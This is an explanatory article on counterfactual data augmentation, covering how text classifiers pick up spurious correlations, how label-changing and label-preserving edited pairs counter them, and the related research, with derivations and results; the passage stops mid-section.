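# Counterfactual data augmentation: training text classifiers on minimally different pairs to reduce spurious correlations

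## Spurious correlations and minimally different pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation is a way of preparing training data for text classifiers, programs that assign each text one label from a fixed set (spam or not spam, toxic or harmless). The person preparing the data makes a slightly altered copy of each labeled text, gives the copy its own correct label, and trains the classifier on originals and copies together. This is meant to keep the classifier from relying on features that merely accompany a label in the training data. Researchers have developed much of the method on sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion, often using film reviews from IMDb.

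### What ordinary training picks up

Nobody writes down rules for a classifier of this kind. Its designers feed some thousands of labelled reviews to a training procedure, which adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. The simplest design, a linear classifier over words, has one number, a weight, for each word in the vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a review and outputs "positive" if the sum exceeds zero. Neural networks such as BERT, a language model from 2018 that many studies in this field adapt to classification, compute something much more complicated. The goal of training is the same, though: find the classifier $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

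$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a measure of how far the output is from the label. The usual name for this is empirical risk minimization.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, inspected the weights that linear classifiers had learned from about 1,700 IMDb reviews. "Romantic" had one of the largest positive weights and "horror" one of the largest negative weights, though neither word states an opinion. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) reports a similar pattern in another collection of film reviews. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, but so did "animated" and "spielberg", and the surname of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal had a larger negative weight than "failure". Topics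 can also correlate with labels. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) reports that IMDb reviews mentioning music leaned positive, although most topics in its review datasets had fairly balanced labels.

Training keeps such words because they help predict the label. Suppose that 70 of every 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. A classifier that slightly lowers its score whenever the word occurs will tend to make fewer mistakes on those reviews than one that ignores it. The same is true of "dull". The average loss doesn't account for why a word accompanies a label, so training rewards the use of both words in the same way. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, call this the core weakness of empirical risk minimization.

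A small mathematical model from Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, makes the symmetry exact. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each text consists of two groups of features:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\sigma_s^2 I).$$

Each group of features clusters around one average in positive texts and the opposite average in negative texts. In the training data, the groups differ only in their means and variances. The important difference appears when the source of the texts changes, because the relation between $x_r$ and the label stays the same while $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ may change. A feature like those in $x_r$ is called a *robust feature*.

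Statistics alone can't define a spurious correlation, so Kaushik and colleagues turn to causality. They call a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. For example, replacing "horror" with "romantic" in a damning review leaves it damning, but replacing "dull" with "gripping" may make the old label wrong. A *spurious correlation* is therefore a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not what makes the label correct.

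Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three origins of such links. The feature and the label may share a cause; if horror films tend to have small budgets, for instance, poor production could explain the bad reviews. Data selection may also create the link, as when someone happens to collect horror reviews from a site with hostile critics. Or the label may cause the feature, as when a website adds a tag to low-rated reviews.

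### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Researchers usually set aside part of a dataset for testing. The test reviews come from the same source as the training reviews, so "horror" is associated with negative labels there too, and a classifier that relies on the word scores well. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) attribute this problem to systematic gaps in how people collect and label data. They think more data of the same kind would not help, because it would have similar gaps.

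An *out-of-distribution test* uses data from a different source, where spurious correlations may not hold. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews might be tested on reviews of household goods. Words for film genres would be little help on the second set, but "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same in both. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical medical example, in which a classifier detects a diagnosis from patient records collected at several hospitals. One hospital sees the disease more often and formats its records differently, so the classifier relies partly on formatting, and its accuracy drops at hospitals outside the training data.

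However, such a drop does not prove that a correlation is spurious. Feder and colleagues point out that "boring" may be a stronger sign of a bad review for books than for kitchen appliances. The strength of the link changes with the source, even though the word is relevant to the opinion.

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from a second task, *natural language inference* (NLI): deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. Take the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", which Kaushik and colleagues use:

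- "Students are indoors" follows from it (entailment).
- "Students are on the soccer field" cannot be true along with it (contradiction).
- "The students are tired" may or may not be true (neutral).

In natural language inference (NLI), the label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. But on SNLI, a large NLI dataset written by crowd workers, a classifier given only the hypotheses reached 69% accuracy, about twice what it would get by always choosing the most common label. The workers' word choices were correlated with the labels. Gardner and colleagues cite the finding that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples but are common in its contradictions.

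A correlation in the data does not show that a given classifier uses it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested for use by having a language model edit surface patterns out of a text while keeping its correct label, then measuring how far the classifier's prediction moved. Of ten patterns that correlate with labels in the NLI dataset MNLI, BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its correlation was very strong (an odds ratio of about 10). In toxicity detection, both classifiers relied on all ten patterns that the method found, six of which involved words for demographic groups.

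Their sentiment result complicates the genre example. On IMDb and one other dataset, BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns they could test. But these patterns were sentiment words, and the edits preserved the sentiment by other means, so the experiment doesn't show whether BERT relies on "horror". The direct evidence for the genre words comes from linear classifiers. BERT and RoBERTa are also small and old by 2026 standards, and larger models may well behave differently.

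### Two kinds of pair

The remedy starts from a *seed text*, an example that already has a label. An editor, human or automatic, produces an *edited text* that differs from it in one respect. The same short review can yield two different pairs:

| | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Seed text | This horror film is dull from start to finish. | Negative |
| Edited text for a label-changing pair | This horror film is gripping from start to finish. | Positive |
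| Edited text for a label-preserving pair | This romantic film is dull from start to finish. | Negative |

The two texts in a *label-changing pair* differ in the *target attribute*, the property that the classifier should detect, which here is sentiment. They share the same genre, a *held-fixed attribute*, so genre cannot predict the label within the pair. In a linear classifier, their scores differ by exactly the weight of "gripping" minus the weight of "dull", because the weight of "horror" is in both sums and cancels out. The pair is meant to teach the classifier which words determine the label.

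A *label-preserving pair* differs in a spurious attribute but keeps the same label. Here the two scores differ by the weight of "romantic" minus the weight of "horror", and the correct label for both texts is negative. A classifier that predicts from genre alone will get one of them wrong, so the pair is meant to teach it to ignore genre.

The choice between label-preserving and label-changing pairs depends partly on what the person preparing the data already knows. To write a label-preserving pair, the editor must already suspect that a feature such as genre is spurious. To write a label-changing pair, the editor only has to change the sentiment, and any feature left unchanged, suspected or not, stops predicting the label within the pair. Joshi and He show in their model that a classifier can learn to ignore spurious features that no editor has changed, provided the edits change all the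 robust features. Real editors seldom meet this condition.

*Counterfactually augmented data* consists of seed texts and their edited versions. If $D$ is the original dataset and $c(x)$ is the edited version of a text $x$ with label $y$, the training set for label-preserving pairs is $D \cup \{(c(x), y)\}$. For label-changing pairs, the new label replaces $y$ in the added examples.

### Where the method came from

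Linguists have long used *minimal pairs*, two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that a language treats the sounds as distinct. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) was an early use of a related idea in text classification. One of the three researchers highlighted the phrases that justified each label in 1,800 film reviews, between eight and nine per review on average. Deleting a highlighted phrase gave a contrast document, which had no label of its own. Training required only that the classifier be less sure of the review's label when given the contrast document than when given the full review. For a positive review $x$ and its contrast document $v$, the weights $w$ had to satisfy $w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$ for some margin $\mu$, with an allowance for exceptions.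 Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2% on held-out reviews from the same collection. The researchers wanted to learn from fewer examples, and they did not test whether the gain holds on reviews from a different source.

Lu, Wu and colleagues introduced the name "counterfactual data augmentation" in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), where they built pairs of texts that share the same label. One of their tasks was coreference resolution, which means finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a system should connect "doctor" with "he" as strongly as it would with "she" if the pronoun were changed. They measured bias as the average difference in score across such pairs. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each training text reduced one system's bias by 66% without lowering its accuracy on the original test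 data. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes the simplest version of the method, in which a program swaps words using a list of 124 gendered pairs.

Swapping a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical in languages where other words must agree with it. The Spanish for "the German engineer is very skilled" is *el ingeniero alemán es muy experto* for a man and *la ingeniera alemana es muy experta* for a woman, so four of the six words change. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that changes only the words that must change when a noun's gender does. In these languages, a minimally different pair differs by the smallest change that still gives a grammatical sentence.

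Swapping words from a list would not turn most negative reviews into positive ones, because people express opinions in too many ways. Kaushik and colleagues therefore paid crowd workers to edit reviews so that their labels changed, and told them to make no unnecessary changes. Workers had no reason to remove "horror" when they reversed a review's verdict, so the word appeared in both the negative review and its positive counterpart. In the combined training set, "horror" no longer predicted sentiment.

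Gardner and colleagues used similar edits for testing. A *contrast set* is a small group of texts close to one test example, usually with a different correct label, written by hand by experts on the dataset. They made contrast sets for ten datasets. On IMDb, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones, while people did about equally well on both. Contrast sets can reveal failures, but a classifier that does well on them may still fail on other texts near the same examples, because nobody can write them all. Gardner and colleagues kept contrast sets out of the training data because a classifier could learn new simple rules from the edited texts, a risk that also applies to counterfactual data augmentation.

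### In what sense the edited text is counterfactual

In causal inference, a counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different. Feder and colleagues write $X(Y=\tilde{y})$ for the text that would have existed had the label been $\tilde{y}$, with all other influences on the text unchanged. They write $X(Z=\tilde{z})$ for the text under another value of an attribute $Z$ that shouldn't affect the label. The second text in a label-changing pair is meant to approximate $X(Y=\tilde{y})$, and in a label-preserving pair it is meant to approximate $X(Z=\tilde{z})$.

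When a reviewer dislikes a film, we can't observe the review that the same person would have written after enjoying it. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, describe the person who edits the review as simulating the missing one. They also offer a second interpretation, in which the words of a review cause its label, as when an annotator reads and judges it, and the editor intervenes on those words. They acknowledge that their causal analysis is speculative and that real text is far messier than their model.

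Even for a film review, the edited text only roughly simulates what the reviewer would have written if they had enjoyed the film. They would probably have mentioned other scenes, and perhaps written more. An editor told to change as little as possible keeps the same scenes and length, which is suitable for training.

Other attributes are even harder to change in isolation. Feder and colleagues ask how anyone could turn a book review into a restaurant review and leave everything else constant. Even changing American to British English is ambiguous. "Colors" clearly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether one takes a text's subject to follow from where its author lives. Feder and colleagues warn that if each editor decides by intuition, it is hard to work out what robustness to expect from training on the edited texts.

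## Why training on pairs changes what a classifier learns

A four-sentence example from He He's talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022) shows the basic effect. It starts with two seed texts, "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). Each word's score is the number of positive texts that contain it minus the number of negative texts that do. "Book" and "good" score +1, "movie" and "boring" score −1, and "the" and "is" score 0. A classifier that used these scores as weights would label both texts correctly, but it would treat "book" as praise.

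An editor now reverses both opinions, which adds "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). The counts change:

| Word | Seed texts only | Seed and edited texts |
|---|---|---|
| book | +1 | 0 |
| movie | −1 | 0 |
| good | +1 | 0 |
| boring | −1 | −1 |
| fascinating | 0 | +1 |
| not | 0 | −1 |

The weights for "book" and "movie" fall to zero, as intended, but unfortunately so does the weight for "good". The editor left "good" in place and inserted "not", so the word now appears in one positive and one negative text, just as "book" does. But "good" usually does signal a positive opinion, and before the edits the classifier would have labeled "The food is good" correctly. Now that sentence scores 0, which favors neither label.

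All the remaining weight is on words that differ within a pair. That is right for "boring" and "fascinating", but less so for "not", because "not boring" would score −2 even though it is mild praise.

### The same effect in a linear model

Most classifiers minimize a loss instead of counting words, but training on pairs affects them in much the same way. Joshi and He use a model simple enough to solve by hand. As before, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the robust features $x_r$ cluster around $y\mu_r$, and the spurious features $x_s$ cluster around $y\mu_s$. Let every feature have variance 1 around its average, and let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, so that the two groups are equally informative.

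Suppose we fit the weights $w$ by least squares, which means minimizing the average of $(y - w^\top x)^2$, and have unlimited data. The best weights satisfy

$$E[xx^\top]\,w = E[xy].$$

Write $\mu = (\mu_r, \mu_s)$ for the two averages together. Then $E[xy] = \mu$ and $E[xx^\top] = I + \mu\mu^\top$, where $I$ comes from the random variation and $\mu\mu^\top$ from the averages. Now try a solution of the form $w = c\mu$. The squared length of $\mu$ is $1 + 1 = 2$, so the left side equals $c(1+2)\mu = 3c\mu$. This has to equal $\mu$, which gives $c = 1/3$ and

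$$w = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\mu_r,\ \tfrac{1}{3}\mu_s\right).$$

The classifier relies on the spurious features exactly as much as on the robust ones.

A clean edit flips the label, moves the robust features to the other class by subtracting $2y\mu_r$, and leaves the spurious features alone. Put seeds and edited texts together and look at the positive ones. Half are seeds, with spurious features around $\mu_s$. The other half started out negative, so their spurious features still cluster around $-\mu_s$. The same holds in reverse for the negative texts. The average of $x_s y$ is therefore zero, and the products of robust and spurious features also cancel between seeds and edited texts. The equation splits into two separate ones:

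$$(I + \mu_r\mu_r^\top)\,w_r = \mu_r, \qquad (I + \mu_s\mu_s^\top)\,w_s = 0.$$

Their solutions are $w_r = \mu_r/2$ and $w_s = 0$. The classifier no longer uses the spurious features, and the weight on the robust ones rises from a third to a half of $\mu_r$.

We can evaluate the new weights by calculating how often each classifier's score has the correct sign. Scores in this model follow a normal distribution, so accuracy depends only on their mean and standard deviation.

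| Link between spurious features and label in the test texts | Accuracy without pairs | Accuracy with clean edits |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92% | 84% |
| None | 76% | 84% |
| Reversed | 50% | 84% |

Training on pairs lowers accuracy by eight points on texts from the original source, because the spurious features help predict the label there. An ordinary test uses texts from that source, so it would make the classifier trained on pairs look like the worse of the two. That classifier does better only when the link between the spurious features and the label weakens enough, and its accuracy doesn't depend on that link.

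Label-preserving pairs lead to the same weights in this model. If an editor moves the spurious features to the other class's average and keeps the label, half of each label's texts again have spurious features around $\mu_s$ and the other half around $-\mu_s$.

The result for label-changing pairs assumes that the edits change every robust feature and no spurious one. If the edits leave a robust feature unchanged, it can't be distinguished from a spurious one in the training pairs, as happened with "good" in the word counts. A spurious feature that changes along with the edit can remain partly correlated with the label.

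### Two causal readings

A classifier may give a spurious feature no weight even if the feature correlates with the label. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) work out when it does get weight, using small causal models in which a hidden factor $z$ links the spurious feature to the label. For film reviews, $z$ might be the budget, which affects both a film's genre and its quality. Let $x_r$ and $x_s$ now be single numbers, measuring the opinion words and the genre words in a review.

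In the first reading, features cause the label: the opinion words determine which one an annotator picks. Setting all the constants in the model to 1 gives

$$x_r = z + u_r, \qquad x_s = z + u_s, \qquad y = x_r + u_y,$$

where $z$ and the three $u$ terms are independent random quantities with variance 1. Genre words correlate with the label here, since both depend on the budget. Yet least squares gives weight 1 to $x_r$ and weight 0 to $x_s$. Once the classifier has the opinion words, the genre words add nothing.

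This changes if the classifier only gets a blurred measurement of the opinion words, $x_r$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The weights become

$$w_r = \frac{3}{3+2\sigma^2}, \qquad w_s = \frac{\sigma^2}{3+2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the opinion words get a weight of 0.6 and the genre words 0.2. As the noise grows, the weight on the opinion words shrinks toward 0 and the weight on the genre words rises toward 0.5. The noisy measurement leaves $x_r$ uncertain, and genre reduces that uncertainty because it also carries information about the budget.

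The words of a review are recorded exactly, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited data represents the relevant features imperfectly, and that this works like measurement noise. For example, a classifier that misses sarcasm represents the reviewer's opinion inaccurately.

In the second reading, the label causes the features. The reviewer already has a verdict, which shapes the opinion words. Genre, a separate attribute linked to the verdict through $z$, shapes the genre words. The genre words get some weight even without measurement noise, because the verdict can't be fully inferred from the opinion words. With all constants again set to 1, the weights are 5/8 for opinion words and 1/8 for genre words. Adding noise of variance 1 to the opinion words changes the weights to 5/11 and 2/11. Joshi and He also model the label as causing the features, which they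 consider closer to how most sentiment and NLI data arise.

An edit removes the spurious correlation under both readings. In the first, the editor sets the opinion words by hand, so they no longer depend on the budget. In the second, the edit changes the verdict and leaves genre as it was. Genre is then unrelated to the label, so its weight is zero however noisily the opinion words are measured. Counterfactually augmented data contains each review with both verdicts, whereas a randomized experiment would assign each review one verdict by chance.

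The causal direction is harder to ignore when working without edited texts. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider two tasks. The first is predicting a film's star rating from a review. Here the rating causes the text, and replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" shouldn't change the prediction. The second is predicting how many readers will vote a product review helpful. Here the text causes the votes, and the review's sentiment shouldn't affect the prediction. In both tasks, they want a classifier $f$ whose output is the same for a text and its counterfactual version, $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$, where $z$ now stands for the attribute to ignore.

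Without the counterfactual versions, training can only enforce a statistical condition that this property implies, and that condition differs between the tasks. For star ratings, predictions should be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. For helpfulness votes, if a hidden common cause links sentiment to helpfulness, predictions should be independent of sentiment across all reviews. A classifier generally can't satisfy both conditions, and enforcing the wrong one may discard useful information. With clean label-preserving pairs, one can compare $f(X(z))$ and $f(X(z'))$ directly, without first determining the causal direction.

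This is convenient because many tasks fit either reading, as Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out.

### A test with random words

Researchers can test a prediction of the causal models without training on any edited text. If the words that editors change correspond to $x_r$, replacing them with noise in the training data should make the classifier rely more on the remaining words, and accuracy should fall most on text from a different source. Replacing the remaining words with noise should make the classifier rely more on the words that editors change, which should improve accuracy on a different source, at least in relative terms.

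Kaushik and colleagues tried this with their 1,700 IMDb seed reviews, in which they knew which spans the editors had changed. They replaced a growing share of the words in those spans with random words from the vocabulary, trained classifiers on the damaged reviews, and tested them on intact reviews from IMDb and from Yelp, a site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses. They then did the same with the words outside the edited spans. One of the classifiers was a support vector machine (SVM), here a classifier over word frequencies that ignores word order. With all the words in question replaced, the average accuracies over five runs were:

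| Training reviews | SVM, IMDb | SVM, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.8% | 79.9% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| Noise in the edited spans | 76.7% | 51.5% | 69.0% | 52.3% |
| Noise everywhere else | 78.0% | 81.4% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM behaved as predicted. Noise in the edited spans lowered its accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and by more than 28 on Yelp, where it did barely better than guessing. Noise in the rest of the text lowered accuracy by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. The edited spans made up less than half of a typical review, so the larger loss on Yelp came from replacing fewer words.

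An SVM trained with noise in the edited spans correctly classified only 17.1% of the edited IMDb test reviews, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier can be wrong that consistently only if it uses a real signal. The editors had reversed the opinions but left the other words unchanged, and those words still predicted the original labels.

BERT fits the prediction less well because it lost accuracy on Yelp in both conditions: 31 points with noise in the edited spans and 14 with noise in the other words. Replacing only 10 to 30% of the other words raised accuracy slightly, to about 85%, but replacing more lowered it. A likely reason for the losses is that BERT depends on word order and context, which random words destroy, while the SVM uses neither.

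To test whether the choice of words matters, Kaushik and colleagues also let an attention-based neural network pick the spans, taking the words to which it gave the most weight. The SVM's accuracy on Yelp was then nearly the same with noise in the chosen words (75.9%) as with noise elsewhere (74.4%). People's choices didn't always produce much contrast either. With the phrases that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted in film reviews, the SVM ended at 59.3% on Yelp with noise in those phrases and 61.6% with noise elsewhere. Longformer, a relative of BERT built for long texts, showed a large contrast, ending at 62.2% and 84.7%.

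The results for natural language inference were different. BERT, trained to tell entailment from contradiction on part of SNLI, scored 75.6% on MNLI, the out-of-distribution test. Noise in the words that people had marked as relevant lowered this to 53.3%, and noise in the other words lowered it to 70.8%. Noise in the marked words also lowered the SNLI score far more than noise in the other words did, whereas on IMDb the two kinds of noise had lowered scores by about the same amount.

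Kaushik and colleagues suspected that their selection of examples had affected this result. They had kept only premise–hypothesis pairs with at least ten marked words, so many pairs had more marked than unmarked words. They repeated the experiment on examples with similar numbers of both. Noise in the marked words still reduced accuracy on MNLI more, from 74.1% to 54.6%, but noise in the unmarked words also reduced it, to 61.9%.

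There is good evidence that human editors find words whose relation to the label carries over to new sources. The evidence that classifiers do better on new sources when they rely less on other words is weaker and comes mostly from sentiment analysis with simpler classifiers. Some loss in performance is to be expected, because a spurious correlation can also hold in the new source. Kaushik and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may be useless for reviews of kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks.

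The noise experiment is also indirect, since none of its classifiers trained on pairs. Wang and Culotta (2020) did train classifiers on pairs in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. Their program identified words likely to determine the label, replaced them with antonyms and assigned the opposite label. After training on the original and edited texts together, the classifier put more emphasis on those words and less on the others. It was 12 to 25% more accurate on texts that people had edited than a classifier trained on the originals alone.

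### When edits break a single word's link to the label

Unlike the features in the linear model, real words don't cluster around averages. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) therefore returns to counting to work out when editing stops a word from predicting the label.

"Competency Problems" (Gardner et al., 2021) defines a *competency problem* as an idealized task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means $p(y \mid x_i) = 1/2$ for every word $x_i$. The definition is based on the view that meaning comes from combinations of words. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

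Actual datasets depart from this ideal, and the paper models the departure as selective rejection. Suppose someone draws texts from a balanced source but discards a negative text containing "amazing" with probability $r$. Out of 100 positive and 100 negative texts with the word, 100 positive and $100(1-r)$ negative ones survive. The positive share is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r},$$

or two thirds if $r = 0.5$. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't bring the share back to one half. It only makes the deviation easier to detect.

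Now someone edits the texts and labels the results. Among the edited texts that contain the word, let $s$ be the share whose label changed, and let $e$ be the share in which the editor added the word. If these events are independent of each other and of the other words, the proof in the paper comes down to

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) - \frac{1}{2} = (1-2s)(1-e)\,\frac{r}{2(2-r)}.$$

The last fraction is the deviation in the original texts, and the first two factors give the proportion that remains. The product is zero in only three cases. If $r = 0$, the original data had no deviation. If $e = 1$, the word occurs only where an editor put it, which would mean adding every missing word to every text. The third case, $s = 1/2$, is the practical option, where half of the edits change the label.

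Counterfactually augmented data includes both the seeds and their edited versions. If every seed has one edited version and every edit changes the label ($s = 1$), a word that editors leave alone ($e = 0$) appears equally often with each label. The formula covers only the edited texts, where it gives the original deviation with its sign reversed, and the deviation in the seeds cancels this. For example, if 70% of the seed reviews containing "horror" are negative, 70% of their edited versions are positive, so half of the texts containing "horror" in the combined set are positive.

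The reversed deviation shows up in practice. In a separate set of runs by Kaushik and colleagues, SVMs trained on seeds, on edited texts or on both had these accuracies:

| Training texts | Accuracy on seed test reviews | Accuracy on edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 seeds | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,700 edited texts | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| Both (3,400 texts) | 83.7% | 87.3% |

An SVM trained only on edited reviews did nearly as badly on the original reviews as an SVM trained only on originals did on the edited ones. Only an SVM trained on both did well on both, but it also had twice as much training data.

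Gardner and colleagues checked their analysis on the expert edits from two contrast sets. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, many edits left the answer unchanged, and the median of $s$ across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions appeared mostly with the answer "yes". In the edited questions, almost no word's share of "yes" answers differed from one half by more than chance would explain. On IMDb, every edit changed the label, so the formula predicts that any word editors left in place will deviate from one half by the same amount as before. Words in the edited reviews did deviate about as much as in the originals.

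The paper stresses that its independence assumptions are very strong, and human edits don't meet them. An editor changes "dull" because it determines the label, so word changes and label changes are not independent. The paper offers its result as a guideline, which is to change the label in about half of the edits, avoid tying label changes to particular words, and keep measuring how strongly each word predicts the label.

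Edits can also leave part of a spurious link in place, especially when a program makes them. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) found that repeating the procedure can remove much of the spurious signal that remains after a noisy first round. Over repeated rounds, the target signal kept high mutual information with the label, meaning it still revealed a lot about the label, while the mutual information between the spurious signals and the label fell. They tested this on six datasets written by people and two generated by language models. Classifiers trained on the augmented data also picked out passages that better matched those human annotators had marked.

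### Whether "good" should count

The zero for "good" in the four-sentence example is a success by the standard of a competency problem. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately, but they consider the word a distraction when the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Most people who prepare training data want accurate classification, so for them the zero is a drawback.

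Eisenstein objects to treating all single-word correlations alike. If most reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" will correlate with positive labels. Only the correlation for "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. It is also more likely to fail in other data, because another group of reviewers may well dislike pizza, while people rarely use "amazing" to complain.

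A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If positive and negative sentences both contain a negation half the time, "delicious" appears equally often under each label, so it doesn't predict the label. Yet changing it to "disappointing" still reverses the opinion of any sentence. The edits left "good" in this position, with one plain use and one negated use. Eisenstein shows that a dataset in which no word predicts the label needs several such balances at once, which makes it "vanishingly rare". We therefore can't tell from word counts which correlations to remove. That requires knowledge of the task, which the editor supplies in a label-changing pair.

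Balancing single words doesn't guarantee that a classifier learns what they mean. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a classifier can still memorize the four phrases. It will then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance two-word combinations, then longer ones, but once every combination is balanced, there is nothing left to learn. They add that people need default meanings because most texts leave out some context. For example, someone who receives a gift is probably happy, and a review that just says "good" is probably positive.

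The word "not" correlates with contradiction in natural language inference (NLI) data, but a classifier that predicts contradiction whenever it occurs will often be wrong. The classifier can't ignore "not" either, because deleting it from a sentence usually changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features like this, which are necessary for the prediction but not sufficient, from irrelevant ones such as the name of a film, and argues that the necessary kind is more common in language tasks.

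The distinction affects what breaking a correlation can achieve. In the same talk, He He presents an experiment in which RoBERTa trained on parts of MNLI chosen so that a spurious feature no longer predicted the label. One feature, a pair of exclamation marks that the researchers had added, was irrelevant to the label. The other was the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which normally goes with entailment. Removing the correlation is enough for an irrelevant feature, because the same words determine the label with or without the exclamation marks. With word overlap, accuracy still depended on the feature, and RoBERTa, which had trained on examples with high overlap, did worse on examples with low overlap. The labels of those examples depend on other words and relations that were rare or missing in the training data, and balancing the labels does not add them.

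## Deciding which attribute to change and which to hold fixed

Before editing any text, someone has to work out which features correlate with the label in the training data, which of those the trained classifier uses, and which are irrelevant to the correct label. Software can do much of the searching and testing, but someone who knows the task has to judge relevance.

### Finding features that go with the label

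The traditional way to start is with a list written by hand. For natural language inference (NLI), the list in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) contains single words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its word overlap with the premise, and the predictions of a BERT model that sees only the hypothesis. Each feature gets a score for how far its labels depart from an even split,

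$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples with the feature, $\hat p$ is the share of them that carry a given label, and $p_0$ is 1/3 for three labels. The score rises with frequency as well as with strength. A word that occurs 100 times, half of them in contradictions, scores 3.5. So does a word that occurs 10,000 times, 35% of them in contradictions.

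In UNMASK, a procedure from August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o list surface patterns that kept recurring in examples from the NLI dataset MNLI but that the task doesn't require. The model read 5,000 examples in small batches, without their labels, and wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. The code for negation, for instance, checks the hypothesis for words such as "never", "no" and "not". A second model, Qwen3-32B, compared the code with the description of the pattern and sent faulty code back for rewriting. Removing duplicates and broken code cut the 625 proposals to 172.

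Running the code on every example shows how often each pattern occurs with each label. Ravuru and Srivastava measured the association by its *odds ratio*, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 combinations, and about 26 would pass a 5% significance test by chance. They therefore corrected for the number of tests, required an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and repeated the test on a held-out 30% of the examples. They kept ten of those that passed, ranked by a mix of odds ratio, frequency, and how reliably the pattern indicates the label.

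Letting a model propose patterns can turn up features that word statistics miss. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, a standard ranking of single words by their association with the label produced ten insults. UNMASK's ten patterns included words for six of the eight demographic groups the dataset tracks, all except "male" and "female". But every pattern has to fit in a line of code, so the procedure can't find shortcuts based on topic or writing style.

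### Testing whether the classifier uses them

A classifier's accuracy reveals little about which features it uses. In an image model, *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained simple classifiers to detect objects. The classifiers averaged 81% accuracy, and still reached 74% when the training images contained no example of the object.

UNMASK's first check uses examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label isn't the one it usually goes with. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often on these than on examples without the pattern, it may be relying on the pattern. All ten MNLI patterns showed this increase for both BERT and RoBERTa. Another feature that often occurs with the pattern could still be the cause, so the next stage edits the pattern out.

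GPT-4o rewrites the example with as few changes as possible, under orders to keep the correct label and not to swap in synonyms. The pattern's own code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without being told what the label should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava computed

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x_{\text{seed}}),$$

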